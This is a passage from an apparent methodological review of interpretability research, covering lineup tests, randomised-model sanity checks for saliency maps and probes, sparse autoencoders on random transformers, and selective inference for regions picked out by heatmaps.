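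Hu and colleagues also separate the claim that a component matters from the claim that it performs a particular operation. The same drop in performance after removing a head may fit several accounts of what the head does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation first, then deriving what an intervention should change, where and when, and what it should leave the same. They also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because a head may be the wrong unit if it does several unrelated jobs or if a group of heads does the job together.

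Some patterns don't yet support any of these claims. Luger and colleagues studied a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that it has a more general function, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. They acknowledge that they don't have a description precise enough to validate. A precise description would let them search the examples for ones that don't fit. For now, anything that loosely resembles the template counts in favour of the guess, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

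### What to decide before the test

Suppose a researcher wanted to know whether same-set suppression holds in ordinary text. The decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Predictive |
| Inputs | News sentences in which a country's name follows at least three cities, exactly one of them foreign |
| Statistic | Share of sentences in which the country's name attends most to the foreign city |
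| Rival explanation | The head picks the city nearest to the country's name |
| Threshold | At least 10 percentage points better than the rival, with a p-value below 0.05 |
| Data | 200 sentences that nobody has used to study this head |

The country's name has to come after the cities because the causal mask stops each word from attending to later ones. The 10-point threshold is a judgement about how large an advantage is worth knowing about. Other researchers might choose a different threshold, but they should choose it before they see the result.

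Researchers often leave the inputs vague. *High-Dimensional Statistics* warns that many findings in the field rest on small sets of examples, which makes it easy to pick the favourable ones. The choice of model raises the same problem. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, points out that most circuit studies examine a single model. A circuit in GPT-2 Small may be absent from GPT-2 Medium, or from a GPT-2 Small trained from a different random start. *Position* cites work in which the heads that mattered most for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers in different training runs. The result about cities concerns one head in one version of Claude, so its natural scope is that head in that version.

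The rival explanation should predict a different result on the chosen inputs. If the foreign city always came last, the test in the table could not distinguish the two explanations, however many sentences it included.

A pattern should be tested on fresh data because it always fits the data that suggested it. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, describe an analyst who notices two clusters in a plot and then tries to confirm them by testing the same data for a difference between the two groups. The groups will differ, because the analyst drew the line between them where the gap was. Luger and colleagues avoided this error by writing the 185 sentences after they had formed their guess.

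Statisticians call an open-ended search for patterns exploratory analysis, and a test of a claim fixed in advance confirmatory analysis. HeadVis is largely a tool for exploration. It can plot a head's queries and keys as points in a plane, and Luger and colleagues use clusters in that plot to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. Buja and colleagues want both kinds of analysis, because an analyst who does only confirmatory work may miss a structure that nobody thought to test for, which they call missed discovery. If Luger and colleagues had measured only how often teams attend to their own players, they would have recorded a low score and investigated no further.

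Not everyone accepts the division. A 2025 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University is titled *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing*. One argument for this view is that a plot can surprise only a viewer who expected something else, so looking is already a rough comparison between data and model. That seems right, but the viewer still needs fresh data, because the surprise that suggested a claim can't also test it.

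### The case for looking

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that interpretability researchers should give visual evidence more weight. They write that mature sciences can rely on single numbers because their researchers know which hypotheses to consider and trust their measurements, but that interpretability is too young for either. For example, a physicist in the 1800s listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and a more precise measurement could not have favoured an explanation missing from the list.

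Olah and Jermyn illustrate the danger of relying on summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They also describe a change to their own group's method for extracting learned features. It looked promising in the summary statistics, and they realized that these were misleading only when they inspected the features. They complain that some papers define a metric, assume that it tracks the property of interest, and then measure it very carefully, which produces accurate error bars for the wrong quantity.

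Olah and Jermyn propose that a picture shows something real when it has a "signal of structure", a pattern too rich to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. Such a pattern must reflect the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Their model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. The cells are too intricate to be a flaw in the lens, and the drawings would be just as convincing if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and reported none of them. Their neural network example is the weights between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These weights form a pattern far too orderly to be random, though people can argue about what it means.

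This is a good answer to the charge of noise, and even to some cherry-picking. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it also works without a prior hypothesis. The difficulty, as Olah and Jermyn acknowledge, is the requirement that the structure has no other source. They make an exception for certain saliency methods, whose striking images mostly reproduce the structure of the input photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had shown such maps beside the output of a simple edge detector and concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether a map depends on the model at all. More generally, when a picture comes from a network applied to a particular input, Olah and Jermyn want researchers to consider every possible source of its structure before they attribute it to the network.

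Attention maps fall under this exception too. The weights between curve detectors don't depend on any input, whereas an attention map depends on the text, word order, the mask and the network. For instance, a diagonal stripe caused by word positions is real structure but not evidence of grammar.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition about individual examples, and that this has already produced illusory progress. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022) gives some support to this concern. Participants saw a model's prediction about a text, with the words that supposedly explained it highlighted. Even when the highlighted words were random, participants often agreed that they justified the prediction, perhaps because they found far-fetched links between the two.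 This doesn't refute Olah and Jermyn, since a random choice of words has no rich structure. But a researcher's certainty about a map doesn't prove that the map meets Olah and Jermyn's standard.

### The lineup: a test that uses the eye

Buja and colleagues proposed a visual test with a known error rate and named it the lineup, after the police procedure. The analyst states a null hypothesis and generates 19 datasets in which it is true, often by shuffling the real data. The same code draws all 20 plots, with the real one in a random position. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data come from the same source as the other 19 datasets, so the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, or 0.05.

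One example compares the daily share returns of the bank HSBC with seven null plots instead of 19. The null plots show the same returns in shuffled order, which removes any pattern over time. For 2005, a calm year, a viewer should struggle to tell the real series from the shuffled ones. For 1998 to 2005, the real series stands out because it has bursts of large swings around the Russian default and the September 11 attacks.

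The viewer of a lineup doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, which is unusual for a valid test. Choosing a feature after seeing the plots doesn't invalidate the test, because the viewer was equally free to choose a feature in any of the null plots. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that one lineup can therefore detect many kinds of departure at once. They ran lineups of residual plots, which show what a fitted model leaves unexplained, and found that conventional tests reported a problem almost twice as often as human viewers did. They consider this an advantage of human viewers, since many of the departures were too small to matter. But it also means that when viewers can't pick out the real plot, this is only weak evidence that there is no departure.

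The lineup protocol strictly limits what viewers may know. Analysts can test themselves with a lineup only once, because afterwards they will recognise the real plot. Li and colleagues advise removing axis labels, legends and other text that might identify the real plot, and suggest making the lineup the analyst's first view of the data. Buja and colleagues describe a warm-up, the Rorschach, in which analysts look at plots that are nearly all null and learn how often they see patterns where there are none.

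An ordinary second look at a plot has no such error rate. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes software that pairs each statistical finding with a visible feature that could confirm or limit it. The paper calls the result a better-scoped interpretation, not a visual test, because the software doesn't compare the plot with null plots.

Several viewers can sharpen the result. Suppose five people look at a lineup of 20 plots and two of them pick the real one. If their choices are independent, the number of correct picks $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and

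$$P(X\ge 2)=1-0.95^5-5(0.05)(0.95)^4\approx 1-0.7738-0.2036\approx 0.023$$

With one correct pick out of five, the p-value would be 0.23, which is no evidence at all.

Viewers of the same lineup aren't fully independent, however, since they all see the same plots. Even when the null hypothesis is true, the real plot may contain an odd streak, and more than one viewer will notice it. In the extreme case, all five viewers always pick the same plot. The probability that they all pick the real one would then be 0.05, the same as for a single viewer, not $0.05^5$.

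VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, corrected for this by letting some plots be more eye-catching than others. The *Appendix to “A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests”* gives the resulting p-value for $c$ correct picks by $K$ viewers of $m$ plots, which simplifies to:

$$P(C\ge c)=\sum_{x=c}^{K}\binom{K}{x}\,\frac{\alpha^{(x)}\,\beta^{(K-x)}}{(\alpha+\beta)^{(K)}},\qquad \beta=(m-1)\alpha$$

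Here $a^{(n)}$ is the product $a(a+1)\cdots(a+n-1)$, or 1 if $n$ is 0. The number $\alpha$, which is unrelated to attention weights, is small when a few plots attract most of the choices. For two correct picks out of five, the p-value is 0.036 if $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.064 if it is 0.1. The same two picks can fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, depending on how distracting the null plots are. Researchers estimate $\alpha$ by showing people lineups in which no plot should stand out.

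Lineups take time and usually require paid viewers. *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) presents software that replaces human viewers for residual plots by scoring the real plot and a set of null plots. Lineups are also limited because they only test the null hypothesis. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) compares lineups to hypothesis tests, and plots that display their own uncertainty to confidence intervals.

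### Lineups and maps of neural networks

Lineups can test patterns in coloured maps. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) shows six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one real and five simulated with no geographical pattern. A single viewer would pick the real map by luck one time in six, so one correct answer proves little. Two independent viewers would both pick it by luck only one time in 36.

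The choice of colours affects how well viewers do in a lineup test. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people judged lineups of four colour-mapped fields. Half of the lineups contained no odd one out, and participants could answer that they saw no difference. The average viewer was best at telling real differences from false ones with a rainbow scale and worst with shades of blue. Two participants were about equally good at this on most of the colour scales, but one was far more reluctant to report a difference. Long and Kay therefore want lineup studies to measure a viewer's ability separately from their readiness to report a difference. If viewers fail to pick out a real heatmap drawn in shades of blue, the colour scale may be the reason.

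No one appears to have published a lineup of attention maps or saliency maps. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, come fairly close in form. They asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in a photograph. The answers depended on whether the map was drawn as a heatmap, contour lines or a plain mask. People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much of the object's surroundings than of maps that covered too little of the object. Zhao and colleagues call their layout reminiscent of lineups, but they included no null maps, so their study measures how people read saliency maps, not whether a given map shows anything.

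The intruder trial in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies learned features in a model of protein structure, is closer to a lineup. A judge sees five short stretches of protein with some positions highlighted. Four come from places where one feature is active, the fifth comes from a place where a different feature is active, and the judge must pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds one time in five. To keep the highlighting from giving the answer away, the researchers copied a real pattern of marks from the first feature onto the intruder. The decoys were imperfect, because the first feature was also active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8 percent of 5,640 trials. A judge who succeeds shows that the four examples share something recognisable, whereas a lineup would test whether the highlighting looks any different from what appears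 when there is no feature to find.

The head that suppresses matching cities would make an easy first subject for a lineup. Luger and colleagues plot its cosines as a grid of countries against cities, where a dark diagonal marks each country's own cities. Shuffling the city columns 19 times would give 19 null grids, and viewers who had never seen the original would almost certainly pick it out. Their success would rule out the hypothesis that the grid contains no relation between countries and their cities, but it would not show that the head responds to nationality. The names of a country's cities also tend to share a language, and shuffling the columns destroys both relations. A lineup can only reject the null hypothesis that generated its decoys. For an attention map, those decoys might come from the same network with random weights.

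## Testing the map against a randomised model

A copy of a network with random weights has the same architecture as the original but has learned nothing. If a method produces much the same map for both networks on the same input, the pattern comes from the input, the architecture or the method rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can run this test without knowing what the correct map looks like, and for most methods it takes little more work than producing the map again.

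### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and redrew the map, then repeated this one layer at a time down the network until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest trained, to see which layers a map depended on.

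In another test, Adebayo and colleagues assigned the training labels at random and trained a new network until it got more than 95 percent of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for this network and a properly trained one. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, the map would not explain the diagnosis.

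Spearman's rank correlation measured how far a map had changed. It is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was calculated once with the signs of the pixel scores and once without. Two other measures compared the maps as pictures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the other measure compares the directions of edges.

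| Method | What it plots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the class score at each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Late-layer activations, weighted by their slopes | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Gradient times input | The slope multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
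| Integrated gradients | The average slope as the image fades in from a blank one, multiplied by the change in the pixel's value | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the method partly reconstructs the input image. Its maps did change visibly when the model was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence.

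*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found a partial failure when it ran cascading randomisation on 40 apple images. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 once the classification layer was random, and to 0.18 once the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second, then fell to 0.32 at the third. SmoothGrad had also been better at pointing to diseased spots, but *FedXCrop* warns against reading much into this, because low-level image structure determines much of the map. A diseased spot often contrasts with the leaf around it, so a map that merely followed contrast might find it too.

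### Why the bird stays visible

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the measures disagreed. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a junco, a small bird, in these maps of one test image after randomising several blocks of the network. The rank correlation without signs, SSIM and the edge measure all reflected the resemblance, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird's outline came from the photograph, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, depended on the network.

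An example with four pixels shows how multiplying by the input does this:

| Pixel value | Slope, trained | Slope, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | 5 | −10 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 40 |

Ignoring signs, the slopes of the two networks have a rank correlation of −0.4, so they do not agree. The products of slope and pixel value, also ignoring signs, have a rank correlation of 1, because the pixel values vary more than the slopes and determine the order. With signs, the correlation of the products is only 0.2. A black pixel has value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the network has learned. This is why a handwritten digit on a black background stays so visible in the map when the network is randomised.

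A linear model shows the same effect in general. If $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, which does not depend on the image, whereas gradient times input is $x\odot w$, each pixel multiplied by its own weight. With random weights, a plot of the gradient is white noise, but a plot of the product is a noisy copy of the image. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input produces similar maps regardless of the weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

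Even a plain gradient can trace the edges in an image when the network is convolutional, meaning that it slides the same small filter across the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, whose units pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area such as clear sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore shows edges even though the network is untrained.

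Whether a method passes can depend on how its map is plotted. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports another group's finding that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if researchers keep the signs. A map that shows only absolute values, like Simonyan and colleagues' original saliency maps, discards the signs, which depended most on training.

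### When two similar maps are both right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail the test because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights it, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps then look alike, and the method fails even though it has described both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, because many show a single object in the centre.

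They therefore designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99 percent accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and neither map looked like the random network's. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's marked both. A third network, trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, also gave a map that clearly differed from the random network's.

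Yona and Greenfeld support these results with example maps, not similarity scores, so they do not show how often the maps differ. But the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. The examples are less useful for interpreting a single map of an ordinary photograph. If an untrained network would have produced the same map, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if the method is not the cause. The remedy is to test on images for which a trained and an untrained network should give different answers. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that once both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

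Binder and colleagues found a different reason why an accurate map might change little when the model is randomised. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers stay trained at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and an accurate map should stay dark there whether the top is trained or random. In the maps of their photographs, water, skin and grass did stay dark. Some networks also have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of such a network left its class scores strongly correlated with the original scores, so an accurate map should not have changed much either.

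They also compared the methods on a test that changes the image instead of the network. They blurred parts of the image and checked whether the class score fell most where the map was brightest. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, although it had done worse under randomisation. Both results can be right, because a map that follows the outline of the main object may locate the pixels the classifier depends on yet show little about what it learned in training.

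### Similarity scores that mislead

Two maps can score as similar on one measure and different on another. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and tested the SplitLRP heatmap method. Between the maps from before and after randomisation, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the edge measure about 0.99, but SSIM was 0.45 to 0.56. A researcher who measured only SSIM would have seen a substantial change.

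Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness for maps without negative values. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) put three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine is 361/365, or 0.99, because both are nearly uniform. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image transformer with built-in explanation maps, reports a cosine of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomisation. But the rank correlation was negative, and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

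SSIM favours noisy methods. When it compares patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method ignored the network and printed fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about 0 and the whole fraction close to 0. The maps would appear to have changed completely, which counts as a perfect result. Binder and colleagues proved that uncorrelated noise achieves the lowest expected SSIM when covariances cannot be negative. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, so some of the plain gradient's success in 2018 may have come from noise.

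*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed two changes to the test, one that averages over samples to reduce noise and another that measures how much more complex the maps become as the network is randomised, instead of comparing the maps directly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, keeps the comparison between maps from the trained network and maps from networks randomised with five different seeds. As controls, it also compares the random networks' maps with each other and all the maps with the input. A correlation of 0.4 between trained and random maps is worrying if two random networks' maps also correlate at 0.4, and a high correlation with the input would suggest that the agreement comes from the input.

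The test remains in wide use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the metrics for evaluating explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. In *GeoXplain* (2026), for example, every method tested on a weather model called Aurora passed once the whole model was randomised, and several maps became almost constant. But if a random network barely responds to its input, even a poor method will produce a blank map and pass. *GeoXplain* cautions that passing does not establish scientific validity.

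### From a comparison to a p-value

A similarity score still leaves the researcher to decide how similar is too similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a hypothesis test that works for any method. The researcher chooses a test statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits the network. For a saliency map, it might be the correlation between each input's score and the effect of changing that input. The trained network gives the observed value $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then builds $B$ null models, runs the whole method on each, and calculates

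$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of null results at least as large as the observed one, and the 1 in the numerator counts the observed result itself. The reasoning is the same as for the lineup, except that a statistic replaces the viewer. Under the null hypothesis, the observed result is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ results.

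With $B=100$, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, when no random network does as well as the trained one. If four random networks do, the p-value is 5/101, or 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five do, it is 6/101, or 0.059. Without the added 1, the p-value would be zero whenever none of the 100 networks matched the trained one, as if no random network ever could. The guarantee against false positives holds for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how small the p-value can be. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, but getting below 0.001 takes at least 1,000.

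A test against randomised models should repeat the whole method, including any search. If a researcher picked the best of BERT's 144 heads, the fair comparison is with the best of the 144 heads in each randomised BERT, not with the same head in each.

### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a layer's activations. High accuracy suggests that the layer encodes the property. All three experiments used 100 randomised networks.

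The sentiment experiment took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged the token vectors at each layer of BERT, and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the 100 reinitialised networks. The improvements over guessing are large enough to remain after a correction for the number of cells, unlike the effects in the same paper's uncorrected correlation map. The random networks probably did well because they still give each word a consistent vector, so the average carries information about which words a sentence contains, and a word such as "terrible" is a strong clue to sentiment.

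The test may have had little power, so it does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The vectors have 768 numbers each, and with tenfold cross-validation each probe trained on only 900 sentences. A probe's accuracy is erratic when it has almost as many weights to fit as examples. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might well find a difference.

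A probe labelled each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The layers looked impressive compared with always choosing the most common label, but only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks, and by a much smaller margin. This confirmed earlier work, which had also found that parts of speech are easiest to read from the middle layers.

In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the transformer layers. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that the probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. That is roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing the vectors through random layers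 reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations ahead. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing might have credited the transformer layers with knowledge that was mostly already in the word vectors.

### Choosing the null model

The geography experiment would have answered a different question if the null models had also had random word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null model and asks researchers to report which one they used. They differ in what they leave intact:

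| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | Also what the word vectors contain | The layers add to the word vectors |
| One block random | The rest of the trained network | This block contributes |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activation vectors | The result depends on particular neurons |
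| Labels shuffled | The whole network and all inputs | The activations have some relation to the labels |
| Partly trained network | What it had learned by then | Later training contributed |

Random rotation is useful for testing a claim about one neuron, such as "neuron 300 tracks sentiment", because it spreads that neuron's activity over many others without removing any information from the layer. It does not help test most linear probes, because the probe can learn to undo the rotation. All 100 null results would then equal the observed one, giving a p-value of 101/101, or 1.

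Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network on shuffled labels to see whether a map depended on what the network had learned. Shuffling the labels for a probe is also a different test, because it leaves the network unchanged and trains only the probe on them. A BERT with random weights would probably pass this version for sentiment, since the words of a review are related to its label.

An unsuitable null model can make a weak claim look strong. A BERT head that has learned only to attend to the previous word will probably score higher than all 100 random networks at finding subjects, because random weights rarely produce such a consistent pattern. The p-value would be 0.0099, but the claim that the head tracks subjects would still be wrong. Full randomisation rules out explanations that need no training. The researcher still has to compare the head with a rule that always picks the previous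 word to rule out that explanation.

The null models should also match the real case in every respect except the one being tested. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether a component does similar work in two tasks by comparing the sets of directions it uses in each. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions overlap by 0.01 on average, and two random sets of ten directions by 0.10. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw random sets of the same sizes as the real ones, and count an overlap as significant only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the overlaps between random sets.

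A layer can contain information and still fail to beat a random network. Many of the BERT layers that failed the parts-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Failing the test means only that it detected no improvement from training. That is a serious problem for the claim that a layer computes parts of speech, but not for the claim that one can read parts of speech from it.

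*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a method for measuring how neurons respond to concepts, and it requires such comparisons. Two of its nine checks are null tests, and a network must pass both before researchers interpret its profile. The other seven only limit what they may conclude.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

The test has raised particular problems for sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for extracting learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict which other words activate the feature.

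Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one of which kept the trained word vectors. They also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. They scored 100 features per autoencoder, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the feature descriptions.

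In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control helps to explain the overlap, because in every other version a given word always starts from the same vector. Even if that vector is random, an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to just that word. In one random model, a feature responded to the word "small". Another responded to "Stark", in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the language model described it in terms of people or entities with authority. A feature can therefore get a fluent description of an abstract concept when it only detects one string of letters.

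Heap and colleagues did find a difference with another statistic, which measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still fitting their descriptions. In random models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders had extracted something from the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual score did not measure it.

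Model size and the kind of data also matter. Heap and colleagues note that the scores did separate trained from random networks in an earlier study of one-layer transformers, and in their own results the gap was larger for the smallest models than for the biggest. In a study of chess, autoencoders worked considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words in a text often match meaningful concepts, whereas a useful idea in chess need not be rare. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to learn anything from trained models.

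In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended the test by randomising part of the autoencoder while leaving the language model trained. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, but fixed some components at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For changing one fact in the model's output while preserving others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

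The editing result is less damaging than it looks. It comes from the mildest restriction, which required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees under this restriction, enough to gain a component of 0.6 along a direction learned in training. That is a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they instead fixed a random encoder, which determines when each feature is active, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

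The results for finding a named concept, such as the sentiment of a text, are harder to dismiss. For each concept, the researchers selected the feature that differed most between positive and negative examples and used it alone to classify texts. In one comparison, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.70 and the one with the random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the random encoder's score to the number of features, because some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

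## Testing a region that the map itself picked out

The highlighted region in a heatmap comes from a search through many candidates. An ordinary test assumes the researcher chose the region before seeing the data, so the p-value comes out too small. Statisticians call this selection bias or double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace the worry to the 1940s and quote a statistician who called the practice "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

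### The brightest of 64 patches

Suppose an image consists of 64 independent patches of pure noise, and each has a score $z$ from the standard normal distribution. The patch that stands out most has $|z|=2.5$. For a patch chosen in advance, the two-sided p-value would be 0.012. But the chance that at least one of the 64 patches is that extreme is

$$1-(1-0.0124)^{64}\approx 0.55$$

More than half of such noise images contain a patch this striking. A researcher who always tested the most extreme patch at the 0.05 level would report a finding in 96 percent of the noise images.

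Selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. Neufeld and colleagues simulated candidates that were all equally good, picked the one with the highest score, and calculated an ordinary 90 percent interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1 percent of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was far better than the others, the figure rose to 89 percent, because that candidate nearly always scored highest and luck had little effect on the choice. Selection bias is therefore worst when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers most need a test.

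### A patch that had to pass a threshold

Now suppose the software reports a patch only if $z$ exceeds 2, and it reports one with $z=2.3$. The naive one-sided p-value is 0.011. However, any patch that passes the threshold has a naive p-value below 0.023, even if the image is pure noise. The fair comparison is with other noise patches that the software would also have reported:

$$P(Z>2.3\mid Z>2)=\frac{P(Z>2.3)}{P(Z>2)}=\frac{0.0107}{0.0228}\approx 0.47$$

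Nearly half of the noise patches that pass the threshold score at least 2.3, so a score of 2.3 is unremarkable. The patch would need a score of about 3.05 for a conditional p-value of 0.05.

The 0.47 is a selective p-value, and the general method is called selective inference. It is calculated from a truncated normal distribution, which is the usual bell curve with everything below 2 cut off and the rest scaled up to an area of 1. Takeuchi describes the idea in *Statistical Test for Explainable AI* as considering only the "parallel worlds" in which the same hypothesis is selected.

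A similar test works for the winner among 64 patches, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. If the winner has $|z|=2.5$ and the runner-up 2.4, the selective p-value is 0.0124/0.0164, or 0.76. If the winner had scored 4.5 against the same runner-up, the p-value would be about 0.0004. The 0.76 differs from the earlier 0.55 because the selective test compares the image only with noise images that have the same winner and runner-up score, while the earlier test used all noise images.

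Neufeld and colleagues argue for the conditional comparison. In another simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0. They widened the 90 percent intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of candidates. The selected candidate's interval contained its true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. A researcher using these intervals would therefore be overconfident in the cases where the selection was wrong. They acknowledge that others are content with a guarantee that holds on average over all selections.

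### From one patch to an attention region

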